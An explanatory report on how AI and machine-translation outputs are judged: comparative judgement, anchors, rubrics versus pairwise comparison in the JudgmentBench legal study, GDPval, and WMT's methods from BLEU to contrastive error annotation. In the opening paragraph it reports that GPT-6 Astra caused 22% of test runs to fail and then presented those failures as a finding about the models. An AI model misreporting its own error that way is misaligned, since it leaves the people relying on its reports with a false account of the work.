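This matters for AI work because the best available output may still be unusable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The two best models met 65% of the rubric items, but the group would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Someone comparing six such reports could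 have picked the best one without learning that it was unusable.

Anchors relate the comparisons to a known standard. An anchor is an output whose level people already know, such as an essay that last year's examiners placed exactly on the pass mark. The judges compare it with the new essays without knowing which it is. A new essay that judges prefer to the anchor three times out of four is above the pass mark, by a distance corresponding to odds of 3 to 1. Several anchors at different grades are safer than one, because any single essay may have peculiarities that put judges off.

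The anchor carries last year's standard into this year's judging. But somebody had to decide that the anchor deserved to pass, and comparing other essays with it cannot show whether that decision was right. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, lets schools run their own assessments outside its national ones. The company's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) explains that a large school can set its own grade boundaries for these assessments with a mix of statistics and human judgement.

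### Better in what respect?

A judge can therefore compare outputs without a standard, meaning a required level of quality, though someone will need one before acting on the result. The philosopher Ruth Chang's work suggests that the judge still needs criteria.

In her introduction to the collection *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a "covering value". For example, one translation may be better than another as a joke, as a guide to the English wording, or as text for a greeting card.

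The respect in which judges compare two outputs can be broad. "Good as a French version of this tweet" covers irony, natural phrasing and closeness to the original, all somehow weighed together. Judges don't have to state this covering value, because people can apply a standard they have not put into words, as the earlier argument about rules showed. But if someone shows judges two outputs and asks only "Which is better?", each judge has to choose her own covering value, and her recorded answer will not show which one she used.

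Chang also thinks that two things can be unequal even though neither is better. Suppose one translation of a novel is livelier and another more exact, and a judge thinks neither is better. If they were equal, correcting one typing error in the livelier version should make it better, but most people would still hesitate to call it better. Chang concludes that the two translations are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers, notably John Broome, think that such cases show only that "better" is vague.

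A judge who must choose between these two translations may pick either, so the model will give them roughly equal strengths. It will do the same for two versions that differ only by a comma. A publisher could toss a coin to choose between the nearly identical versions, but it would be foolish to choose between the two translations that way, because a reader who wants exactness has a good reason to choose the exact one.

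### How preferences go round in a circle

Judges with different respects in mind can produce results that fit on no scale at all. Take the three French versions of the tweet about the doctor's office: the *rien de tel* version, the word-for-word version, and *Ah, les joies de la salle d'attente !* Three people judge them for a greeting card. One cares about the irony, one about closeness to the English, and one about length, since space on the card is tight. Their rankings are:

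| Version | Irony | Closeness | Shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rien de tel* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd (15 words) |
| Word-for-word | 3rd | 1st | 2nd (13 words) |
| *Ah, les joies* | 2nd | 3rd | 1st (7 words) |

Two of the three judges prefer the word-for-word version to *rien de tel*, two prefer *rien de tel* to *Ah, les joies*, and two prefer *Ah, les joies* to the word-for-word version. Each judge is consistent, but their pooled choices form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in the eighteenth century.

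The Bradley-Terry model still produces a scale. Each version has won three of its six comparisons, so all three get the same strength, and the model predicts that each will beat either of the others half the time. Judges who saw no difference between the versions would produce the same scale. The problem is visible only in the results for individual pairs, where one version wins two times in three instead of half the time.

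One person's preferences can also form a circle if her criterion depends on which pair she is comparing. The word-for-word and *rien de tel* versions are about equally long, so an editor might compare them phrase by phrase and choose the closer one. The word-for-word version and *Ah, les joies* look so different that she may stop checking phrases and choose the one that sounds alive. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. Some people chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, when the chances looked almost the same, but chose the better chance of winning between the gambles at the two ends of the series.

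Psychologists disagree about how common such cycles are, because ordinary inconsistency also produces them. If a judge tosses a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight possible results are cycles. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that judges are comparing different pairs in different respects, unless it recurs when they repeat the comparisons.

The obvious remedy is to tell the judges what to compare. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare pairs of web pages that AI models had built to the same request. Two experts working without guidance gave the same verdict (first, second or tie) on 65% of pairs. With a rubric listing what each request called for, agreement rose to 92% on a smaller set of pairs.

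Much of that gain involved ties. With ties excluded, the experts agreed on 91.3% of pairs without the rubric and 95.5% with it. They mostly agreed on which page was better but differed on how much better it had to be to win. A judge who may declare a tie needs such a threshold, so even a comparison can require a kind of standard.

### Comparative judgement in schools

In the usual school version, a teacher sees two pieces of writing on a screen and chooses the better one without scoring either. Software combines many teachers' choices into one scale. Sophie Verhavert and colleagues reviewed such assessments in 2019 and found that reaching a reliability of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, took roughly 10 to 14 comparisons of each piece.

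Researchers have argued about how far to trust these reliability figures. The usual statistic is the share of the spread in the estimated strengths that estimation error does not explain:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − average error variance) ÷ variance of the estimates

If the estimates have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.75. The dispute concerns adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match pieces that seem similar in quality. This seems efficient, because we learn more from a close contest than from an obvious one. Alastair Pollitt, who developed the method for schools, reported reliabilities above 0.9.

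In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can inflate the statistic, even enough to make judges who choose at random appear reliable. To see how this can happen, suppose 64 essays go through a six-round tournament in which each essay always meets another with the same number of wins, and the judges toss coins. After the first round 32 essays have a perfect record, after the second 16, and after the sixth one.

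Random pairing would also produce about one essay with six wins. But in the adaptive tournament, that essay has beaten an unbeaten opponent in every round, so the model places it far above the rest. The reverse happens at the bottom. This spreads out the estimates, and because the model treats the contests as close and therefore informative, the calculated errors are also small. Both effects raise the reliability figure, even though the essays' positions are due entirely to chance.

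Pollitt replied that Bramley had not simulated the method as people actually used it, and that the real inflation was much smaller. The size of the effect depends on how the items are paired. A safer check is to divide the judges into two groups, let each build its own scale, and see whether the scales agree. If the judges were choosing at random, the two scales would be unrelated.

No More Marking has added AI judges to its human ones, and by February 2026 it had used both to assess nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes a trial in which the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment of the same school year.

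A disagreement between judges matters little when the essays are nearly equal in quality, but preferring one of the worst essays to one of the best is a serious mistake. The scale helps distinguish these cases by showing how far apart the two essays were. No More Marking says it has yet to find a major disagreement in which it thinks the AI was wrong, though this is the company's own judgment. It does report that when AI transcribes the handwriting before judging, the transcription sometimes makes better sense than the original, so the judge assesses something the child did not write.

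Checking whether scores predict another result is a better test, because a bad judge could fail it. About 23,000 pupils took both a Year 2 assessment in February 2025, which only humans judged, and a Year 3 assessment that October. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that the October scores from AI judges and from human judges both correlated highly with the February scores. Correlations between the company's human-judged assessments are routinely above 0.7, but the correlation was only 0.5 when it had AI mark single pieces on an absolute scale. It ran those trials earlier, so better models may explain part of the improvement. A judge who rewarded long pieces might also do well on this test, because children who write a lot one year probably write a lot the next.

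In another of the company's comparisons, almost half the schools in the Year 3 assessment chose AI judges, and the average score was 493 both for them and for the schools that chose human judges. Equal averages don't show that the AI ranked the right children highest, and because schools chose their own type of judge, the two groups may have differed. The AI-judged scores were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 against 46, and the company could not explain why. In its first national history assessment, where essays must also get the content right, the AI agreed with human decisions 77% of the time, compared with about 85% for writing.

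No More Marking normally gives these AI judges a list of criteria, so its results support using a rubric to compare pieces rather than to score them one at a time. The company is also testing a version in which the AI judges first, then describes what the best pieces share and what the weakest pieces share.

AI has done poorly at giving single marks elsewhere too. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI marks fell in the right degree class for only 35% to 63% of work, depending on the university. The marks clustered towards the middle and depended too much on surface features such as essay length. The project does not show that comparison would have fixed these problems, and length affects comparisons as well.

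### Lawyers judging legal work

A fair test of rubrics against comparisons needs a separate way to tell which gave the right answer, because each method amounts to its own definition of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this by producing legal work whose intended order of quality they knew in advance.

The researchers took 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to write questions a court could put to potential jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels. Its instructions listed six dimensions of quality (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 answers for each task at each level, so that no result depended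 on one unusually good or bad answer.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven came from two large American firms and the others came through Snorkel AI, a data company. On each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers switched methods with each task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

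| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the three levels in the intended order and averages 0 if it orders them at random. The researchers calculated it for each task after pooling all the lawyers' judgements, then averaged the results across tasks. For rubrics, the second row shows how often the higher-level answer got the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

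Rubrics look useless in the first row but only somewhat worse in the second. Much of the difference comes from pooling. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison has a two-in-three chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. So pooled comparisons from many lawyers recovered the order very well, but a single lawyer choosing between two memos still contradicted it a third of the time. The second row is more relevant to anyone who plans to ask a single expert.

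Adding more graders might not have fixed the rubrics. When the researchers compared two answers from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same points about three-quarters of the time. The criteria were mostly things that answers at every level had, or that answers at every level lacked.

All eight AI judges in the study also favoured the higher level more often when they compared answers than when they scored them. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did so 89.0% of the time in comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. One reason for the low rubric results was that GPT-5.4 took off more points for faults as the answers got better. Longer answers may have given it more to penalise.

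Length is a serious problem for the main result. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. The lawyers did not simply choose the longer answer, since they would then have been right almost every time, but length could still have influenced them.

To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. Each lawyer saw pairs she had judged before, but with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

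A simple model separates the effects. Let *L* be the advantage an answer gets from being longer and *Q* the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points:

- before the reversal: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- after the reversal: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *L* = 13.3, and then *Q* = 7.0. So about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. The model implies that the excellent answer would have won 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because length may have raised the rubric scores too, and nobody measured by how much.

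This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal answer may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and asking a model to write more may have improved the weaker answers. The estimate of *Q* also depends on the assumption that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. With only 12 lawyers, any value of *Q* from about 1 to 13 points fits the data.

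Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that a rubric's author would struggle to list. Their experiment could hardly test this, because the differences between the answers came from a prompt that named six dimensions. Although the lawyers never saw the prompt, the researchers had already stated the target in a few words. A rubric made of those six dimensions might have recovered the order of the answers just as well, but the lawyers did not try one. In five existing rubrics that the researchers checked, 80% of the items matched one of the six dimensions, most often completeness.

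All six dimensions also rose and fell together. A lawyer who cared most about precision and one who cared most about nuance would therefore tend to choose the same answer, so the design largely removed the conflicts between dimensions that cause cycles. The researchers also made answers that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others, but only GPT-5.4 judged them. It favoured the answer with the higher average 58% of the time in comparisons and 45% with rubrics.

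The most senior lawyers, those with 20 or more years of experience, favoured the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years, which is another reason to question the target. The seniors may have been less careful, or a partner who has read thousands of memos may not want one twice as long, in which case the seniors were better judges and the intended order was partly wrong. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

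Comparison saves time with three answers, where both methods take three judgements, but it would not with a hundred essays. If each essay were compared 12 times, the judges would need 600 comparisons, since each comparison covers two essays. At the lawyers' pace, these would take about 19 hours, while scoring each essay once with a rubric would take about 8. The comparisons would be more reliable than a single score, but a school choosing between the methods should weigh that against the extra hours. It should also consider that a pupil would learn little about why she lost marks from a list of the essays judged better than hers.

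### Machine work against professional work

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares a model's work with a human professional's. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each calls for something a professional would deliver, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field sees the task and both pieces of work, without knowing which is which, and ranks them. Epoch AI describes the result as a win, tie or loss for the model.

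When GDPval launched, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases across 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out.

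The 84.9% figure means much more than a high place in a ranking of models because it compares GPT-5.5's work with professionals' work. But it counts ties as well as wins, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 did better 84.9% of the time. It also doesn't show how bad the other 15.1% were, since a spreadsheet that loses because its layout is dull counts the same as one that loses because its totals are wrong.

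The experts may also have compared the outputs on different qualities. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won outright on 48% of PowerPoint presentations and 46% of PDFs, but on only 14% of plain text tasks. Good layout may have helped it on the presentations and PDFs, or the plain text tasks may have been harder for it.

The type of task matters at least as much as the anchor. GDPval's tasks are well specified, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions or revise a draft, a limit that OpenAI acknowledges. The Remote Labor Index also compares AI work with a paid professional's, but on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and 3D design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8% on this index, from Claude Fable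 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

Other rankings leave out the human anchor and compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the Bradley-Terry formula with different units, so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Claude Opus 5.5's nine-point lead means that it should beat Muse Wonder Full about 51% of the time.

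Those ratings don't show whether an employer could use the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on the group's own tasks again in November. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

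## How translation evaluators work without one right answer

Like Epoch AI, translation researchers need to know both which output is best and whether it is good enough to use. WMT, a yearly conference where universities and companies test machine translation systems on the same new texts, began in 2006. Its organisers have since made five changes to how people judge the translations, mostly to fix a fault in the previous method.

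### Many good translations, for different purposes

The tweet about the doctor's office can be translated well into French in many ways. A writer could begin with *Rien de tel que* or *Quoi de mieux que* ("What could be better than"). She could call the wait *une bonne longue attente* or *une attente interminable*, and place it *chez le médecin*, *chez le docteur* or *au cabinet médical*. She could end with *pour me calmer les nerfs*, *pour calmer mes nerfs* or *pour apaiser mes nerfs*. These choices combine freely, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions, and she could write others with a different structure, such as *Ah, les joies de la salle d'attente !* Some of the 36 are better than others, but most would be acceptable.

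Whether a translation is faithful also depends on what it is for. For its latest test, WMT (2026) announced that each text would come with instructions, and that ignoring them would count as a translation error. One instruction might ask for a formal version of a post full of slang, while another might ask the translator to keep the writer's "yuhuuuuuu" and "WHAT?!?!" in the new language. The same formal French sentence could be right under the first instruction and wrong under the second.

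### The reference translation as an answer key

Developers change their systems constantly and can't pay people to reread thousands of sentences each time, so they want a score that a program can compute. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, which became the usual automatic score for machine translation. BLEU scores a system's output by how closely it matches a professional's translation.

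The program counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference translation, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. (A word that occurs once in the reference counts only once, however often the output repeats it.) If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares, then:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. It equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output.

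A professional might translate the tweet as *Une longue attente au cabinet du médecin, voilà qui devrait calmer mes nerfs*. This version is good because *voilà qui devrait* ("now that should") carries the irony. The table shows how closely the two machine versions from the start of the report match it.

| Matching runs of | Word-for-word version | *Rien de tel* version |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 9 of 13 | 5 of 15 |
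| Two words | 5 of 12 | 1 of 14 |
| Three words | 2 of 11 | 0 of 13 |
| Four words | 1 of 10 | 0 of 12 |

The word-for-word version scores about 0.27. The *rien de tel* version scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The better translation scores lower only because the professional happened to keep the structure of the English sentence.

BLEU was designed to score whole collections of text, where pooling the counts makes such zeros rare. It also allows for several references. But pooling doesn't help a system that translates freely throughout, and three or four references cannot cover 36 versions of one tweet.

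The quality of the references also matters. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation* (2024) used Czech references from sources ranging from ordinary translation agencies to academics who study translation. The choice of references affected how well automatic metrics judged individual passages.

WMT's 2022 report on metrics had "Stop using BLEU" in its title. It favoured newer metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict the scores people give translations. Some of them compare the output with a reference translation, and others need only the original text and the output. References remain useful even so, and the 2025 report on automatic evaluation by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues has "References Still Help" in its title.

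One weakness of trained metrics is that developers can also train translation systems on them. In 2025 WMT's organisers combined several metrics into one automatic ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they cautioned that it might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own drafts, and said that human judgements would replace it. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had trained it with metrics closely related to the organisers', came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human annotators put it below the best system in most pairs.

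The gap was widest for Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. They gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which was in the middle of the automatic ranking. This is probably because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian variety. A metric that has no information about the required variety will probably miss this error, however well it judges meaning.

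### From rankings to scores out of 100

At the first WMT, annotators rated each translation for fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the organisers switched to ranking in 2007 because they wanted annotators to agree more with each other and with their own earlier judgments. Annotators then ranked five translations of a sentence at a time.

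One ranking of five translations yields ten pairwise results, so the method collects a lot of information quickly. But like any comparison, it doesn't show whether a translation is good enough. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive ESA* that ranking can also be unfair, because a system that happens to appear beside strong rivals will lose more often. Researchers can correct for this with a statistical model like those in the previous section, but the resulting scores are harder to interpret than a simple average. Ranking also suited single sentences better than whole articles, because five versions of an article are hard to fit on a screen and even harder to keep in mind.

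In 2016 WMT moved to **direct assessment**, in which an annotator saw one translation at a time and scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers could now average the scores, and the task was simple enough for crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. In some versions the annotator compared the translation with a reference instead of the original, so she didn't need to know the original language, but a poor reference could mislead her.

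These single scores are noisy, since one person's 70 may be another's 85. Song and colleagues say a reliable result needs at least 15 judgements per item. A bigger problem was that, as machines improved and crude errors became rare, crowd raters began to score good human translations below machine ones.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators rescore the best systems from WMT's 2020 tests for English to German and Chinese to English. The professionals read each translation as part of a whole document and marked every error they found. Their rankings differed substantially from those of the crowd workers, who had ranked some machine systems above human translations. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers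 did.

The researchers had changed who judged, how much text the judges saw and what they wrote down, so the result can't be credited to error marking alone. Still, it cast doubt on claims, based on crowd scores, that machines had caught up with human translators. According to *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a paper on finding errors in Arabic translations, the study established expert error marking as the reference method for evaluating machine translation.

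### Marking errors and adding them up

Freitag's professionals used **MQM** (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme that dates from 2014. The annotator highlights each error, gives it a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or unnatural style, and calls it major if it significantly changes the meaning and minor if it doesn't. She never gives an overall mark. A program adds up penalties for the errors, so a lower total is better and a text without errors scores zero.

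Freitag and colleagues published weights that deduct 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The exceptions are a minor punctuation error, with a deduction of 0.1, and a passage too garbled to count as a translation, with a deduction of 25.

Song and colleagues illustrate the method with two English versions of a Chinese report on tourism in Singapore. The first contains a major mistranslation, "before the new crown epidemic", which renders the Chinese short name for the coronavirus literally. It also has a minor grammatical error, a sentence that begins with "Return to the level of". The second version has three minor errors, two of style ("full-year" and "up") and one of accuracy ("pre-coronavirus").

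- First version: 5 + 1 = 6 points
- Second version: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points

The second version has more errors but the better score. That seems right here, because a reader who meets "new crown epidemic" may not know what the sentence is about. But the ranking depends on someone's decision to count a major error as five times as bad as a minor one. In its 2026 task for automatic evaluators, WMT starts from 100 and takes off 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. The two versions then score 87.5 and 92.5, so their order stays the same. But a translation with five minor errors, which would tie with one containing a single major error under the older weights, scores lower under the newer ones, 87.5 to 90. Weights raise the same difficulty in the essay rubrics discussed earlier.

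MQM is also slow, and only trained experts can do it, which is a serious obstacle for languages with few professional translators. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Error Span Annotation*. In their method, **ESA**, the annotator marks errors as major or minor but does not classify them by type, then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. Because she has the marked errors in front of her when she chooses the score, it should be steadier than a score from direct assessment. In a trial on English to German, ESA was faster and cheaper than MQM and just as useful for ranking systems. WMT adopted it in 2024.

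ESA combines a list of errors with an overall score, and no formula connects the two. An annotator may mark three small errors and still give 95, or mark none and give 80 because the passage is dull. Song and colleagues see a risk of subjectivity in this. The overall score is also the only place in either scheme where an annotator can take account of something she could not highlight.

People don't agree very well about the errors themselves either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured how closely the stretches of text marked by two human annotators matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was at most 0.51, and only 0.10 for the label "no error". Annotators also agreed less about minor errors than about major ones, which matters more as translations improve and most remaining errors are minor.

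### What WMT found in 2025

The 2025 campaign covered 60 systems. Research teams submitted 36, and the organisers collected the other 24 from online services and general-purpose language models. People judged about 18 systems for each of 16 language pairs, using ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Most annotators were professional translators or linguists, but some pairs relied on students, paid online workers who had performed well before, or staff of a company that develops language models.

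The organisers also commissioned human reference translations for 15 of the 16 language pairs. These reached the top group in only six pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of the 16. For English to Chinese, the human translation averaged 82.1 and ten systems scored higher. For English to Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best system scored 77.6.

Kocmi and colleagues caution that the agencies' translations get less checking than a published novel or a sworn legal translation, and that the annotators may have preferred a certain style. Even so, the annotators rated the reference translation below some of the systems' translations in nine of the 15 language pairs. A metric that rewards resemblance to such a reference will give a system a lower score for improving on it.

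Agreement between annotators varied widely by language. On passages that everyone working on a language pair had judged, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya. The Arabic systems' average scores ran from about 1 to 77, so anyone could tell a good translation from a bad one, whereas the Chinese averages all lay between 70 and 89. The higher agreement on Arabic therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators were more careful. As with Ferstler and colleagues' novel readers, agreement depended a good deal on how obvious the difference was.

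The Maasai scores are hard to interpret. The best system averaged 9.8 out of 100, and the commissioned human translation averaged 9.6. Either that translation was nearly worthless or the annotators were judging it by something other than its quality, and they agreed too little for us to tell which from the scores.

Time is also a poor guide to how well annotators agree. They spent an average of 23 seconds on a passage translated from English to Ukrainian and 101 seconds on one translated from English to Italian, although the English passages were the same and were usually about a hundred words or longer. Twenty-three seconds is hardly enough to read the English, unless the annotator remembers it from another system's translation. Yet the Ukrainian annotators agreed with each other slightly more than the Italian ones did, and across the languages neither speed nor the number of marked errors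 predicted agreement.

A researcher who looked closely at the Serbian annotations found that annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the task required Cyrillic. When a translation was in Latin letters, some annotators marked every word as an error, but their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. They all noticed the same fault but didn't agree on how much it mattered.

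### Two or more translations at once

The ranking method that WMT gave up had the advantage of showing annotators what another translator had done with the same sentence. Song and colleagues tested whether error marking could offer the same advantage. Professional translators judged the same news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking anything. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods.

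The researchers measured how much the three agreed on which of two translations was better, using a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | One at a time, with errors | Side by side, with errors | Side by side, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement between annotators was low in every setting, perhaps because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Comparing translations barely improved agreement on its own. The clearest gain came when annotators both compared the translations and marked the errors, and only in German. Marking errors in two translations side by side took about 20% longer than marking them in one translation at a time, while choosing the better translation without marking errors took about 60% less time. A developer who needs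 a ranking but no explanation might reasonably prefer the faster method.

Seeing two translations together made a much larger difference to consistency. When both contained the same error, annotators who saw them separately marked it the same way in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Annotators who saw them side by side did so 67% and 79% of the time. When translations were shown separately, one system could be rated worse than another because an annotator had noticed an error in its translation and missed the same error in the other's. Working side by side, the Chinese to English annotators also marked more major accuracy errors, 3,027 instead of 2,120. Part of the increase came from errors they had previously classed as style or terminology, but a check of 50 passages from one system turned up many that they had overlooked.

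Some of this improvement may not come from comparison. The annotators did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, and consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points between translations that nobody had seen side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing pairs sharpened the annotators' general sense of what an error is, but another year of practice could have had the same effect. The choice of method hardly changed the order of the systems. Within each pair of systems that the researchers compared, the three methods agreed on the better one every time for Chinese to English, and all but once for English to German.

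Zouhar and colleagues extended the idea to ESA. In their contrastive version, annotators see several translations of a document side by side, mark the errors in each, and give each a score. The new guidelines also define the scores by how much work a translation still needs, which an annotator can judge without a theory of good prose. A translation that deserves 85 to 100 needs little or no proofreading, one that deserves 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one that deserves 20 or below needs retranslating from scratch.

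The researchers tested the method on English-to-Japanese translation, using ten translations of each text, one of them human. Showing three at once cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores from 20.0 to 17.0 points. However, annotators were no more consistent when they scored the same translation twice (a gap of 10.5 points, compared with 9.7 before). Showing a translation alongside a stronger one lowered its score by about half a point on average, which is too little to matter for most purposes.

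When annotators saw three translations at once, they marked fewer errors per passage (1.5, down from 1.9) and gave all ten translations higher scores. They may have stopped marking errors that weren't there. Or an awkward phrase may have started to look normal once two or three systems had used it, which would make the annotators' greater consistency worrying.

The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four. The texts came from WMT25, whose official ranking for English to Japanese had put the human translation first. The study used only part of the test set, with different annotators and a different selection of systems. The ranking of the best human work seems to depend on such choices, even among professionals.

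WMT adopted the contrastive method for its 2026 campaign, and its organisers presented the results in Budapest at the end of October. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their paper under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The organisers planned to stop using automatic scores to choose which systems people judge, and not to publish an automatic ranking beforehand. Many language pairs would have no human reference. For others, the "reference" given to automatic evaluators might be machine output, with or without a person's corrections.

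### When there is nothing to mark

Through these changes, WMT's organisers came to rely on finding errors. An annotator can usually locate an error and suggest a correction. She can point to "new crown", suggest "coronavirus", and expect anyone who knows both languages to agree. She would find it much harder to say what an excellent translation of the tourism report must contain. As with Sibley's delicacy, quality is easier to rule out than to guarantee, and a list of errors can show that a translation is bad even if nobody has defined a good one.

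But a translation can pass every such test and still be flat. *Une longue attente chez le médecin devrait me calmer les nerfs*, for example, is correct, natural French and has the same meaning as the tweet. An annotator could easily find nothing to mark, and it would then score zero under MQM, the same perfect score as the *rien de tel* version. A strict annotator could object under MQM's style category, but she would have to choose which words to highlight, and none of them is wrong.

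The problem is worst in literature. At WMT25, literary texts received the highest scores of any type. The best system averaged 98.3 on them and 87.7 on news for English to Chinese, and 98.4 and 88.9 for English to Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that error marking is partly responsible, because a translation may contain no technical errors and still lose the author's voice or be less enjoyable to read. A simpler explanation is that the literary source may have been easier to translate. It was two chapters of an amateur English story, and the organisers selected difficult news texts but had too few stories to do the same for literature.

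Readers of published novels were less impressed by machine translation. In a study by Ferstler and colleagues, readers called the machine translations "fine" but preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons of long excerpts and 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. They valued its clarity, its ease and how far it drew them in. Their highlighting also showed that the machine translations varied more in quality within a single book. Averaging over many passages can hide this variation, even though readers notice when it pulls them out of the story.

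Ferstler's readers were not translators, and they did not count errors. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, 2025) compares error counting with choosing between translations. When students marked errors under MQM, the scheme that had restored human translators' lead over machines in news, nearly 60% of the human literary translations came out no better than machine versions. When evaluators instead picked the best and worst from a set of translations, they identified the human ones 80% to 100% of the time, and expertise helped.

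This comparison assumes that the human translation was better each time. That is plausible for published literary work, but it partly builds the conclusion into the test, because an evaluator who could recognise a human style and always preferred it would get full marks.

The researcher who examined the Serbian results tried an obvious remedy, counting virtues as well as faults. While marking errors again in 40 documents, the researcher kept finding passages that departed from the English but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural in Serbian, and began marking them as "rewards". The decision came from reading the translations, much like the new criteria that developers in Shankar and colleagues' study added partway through.

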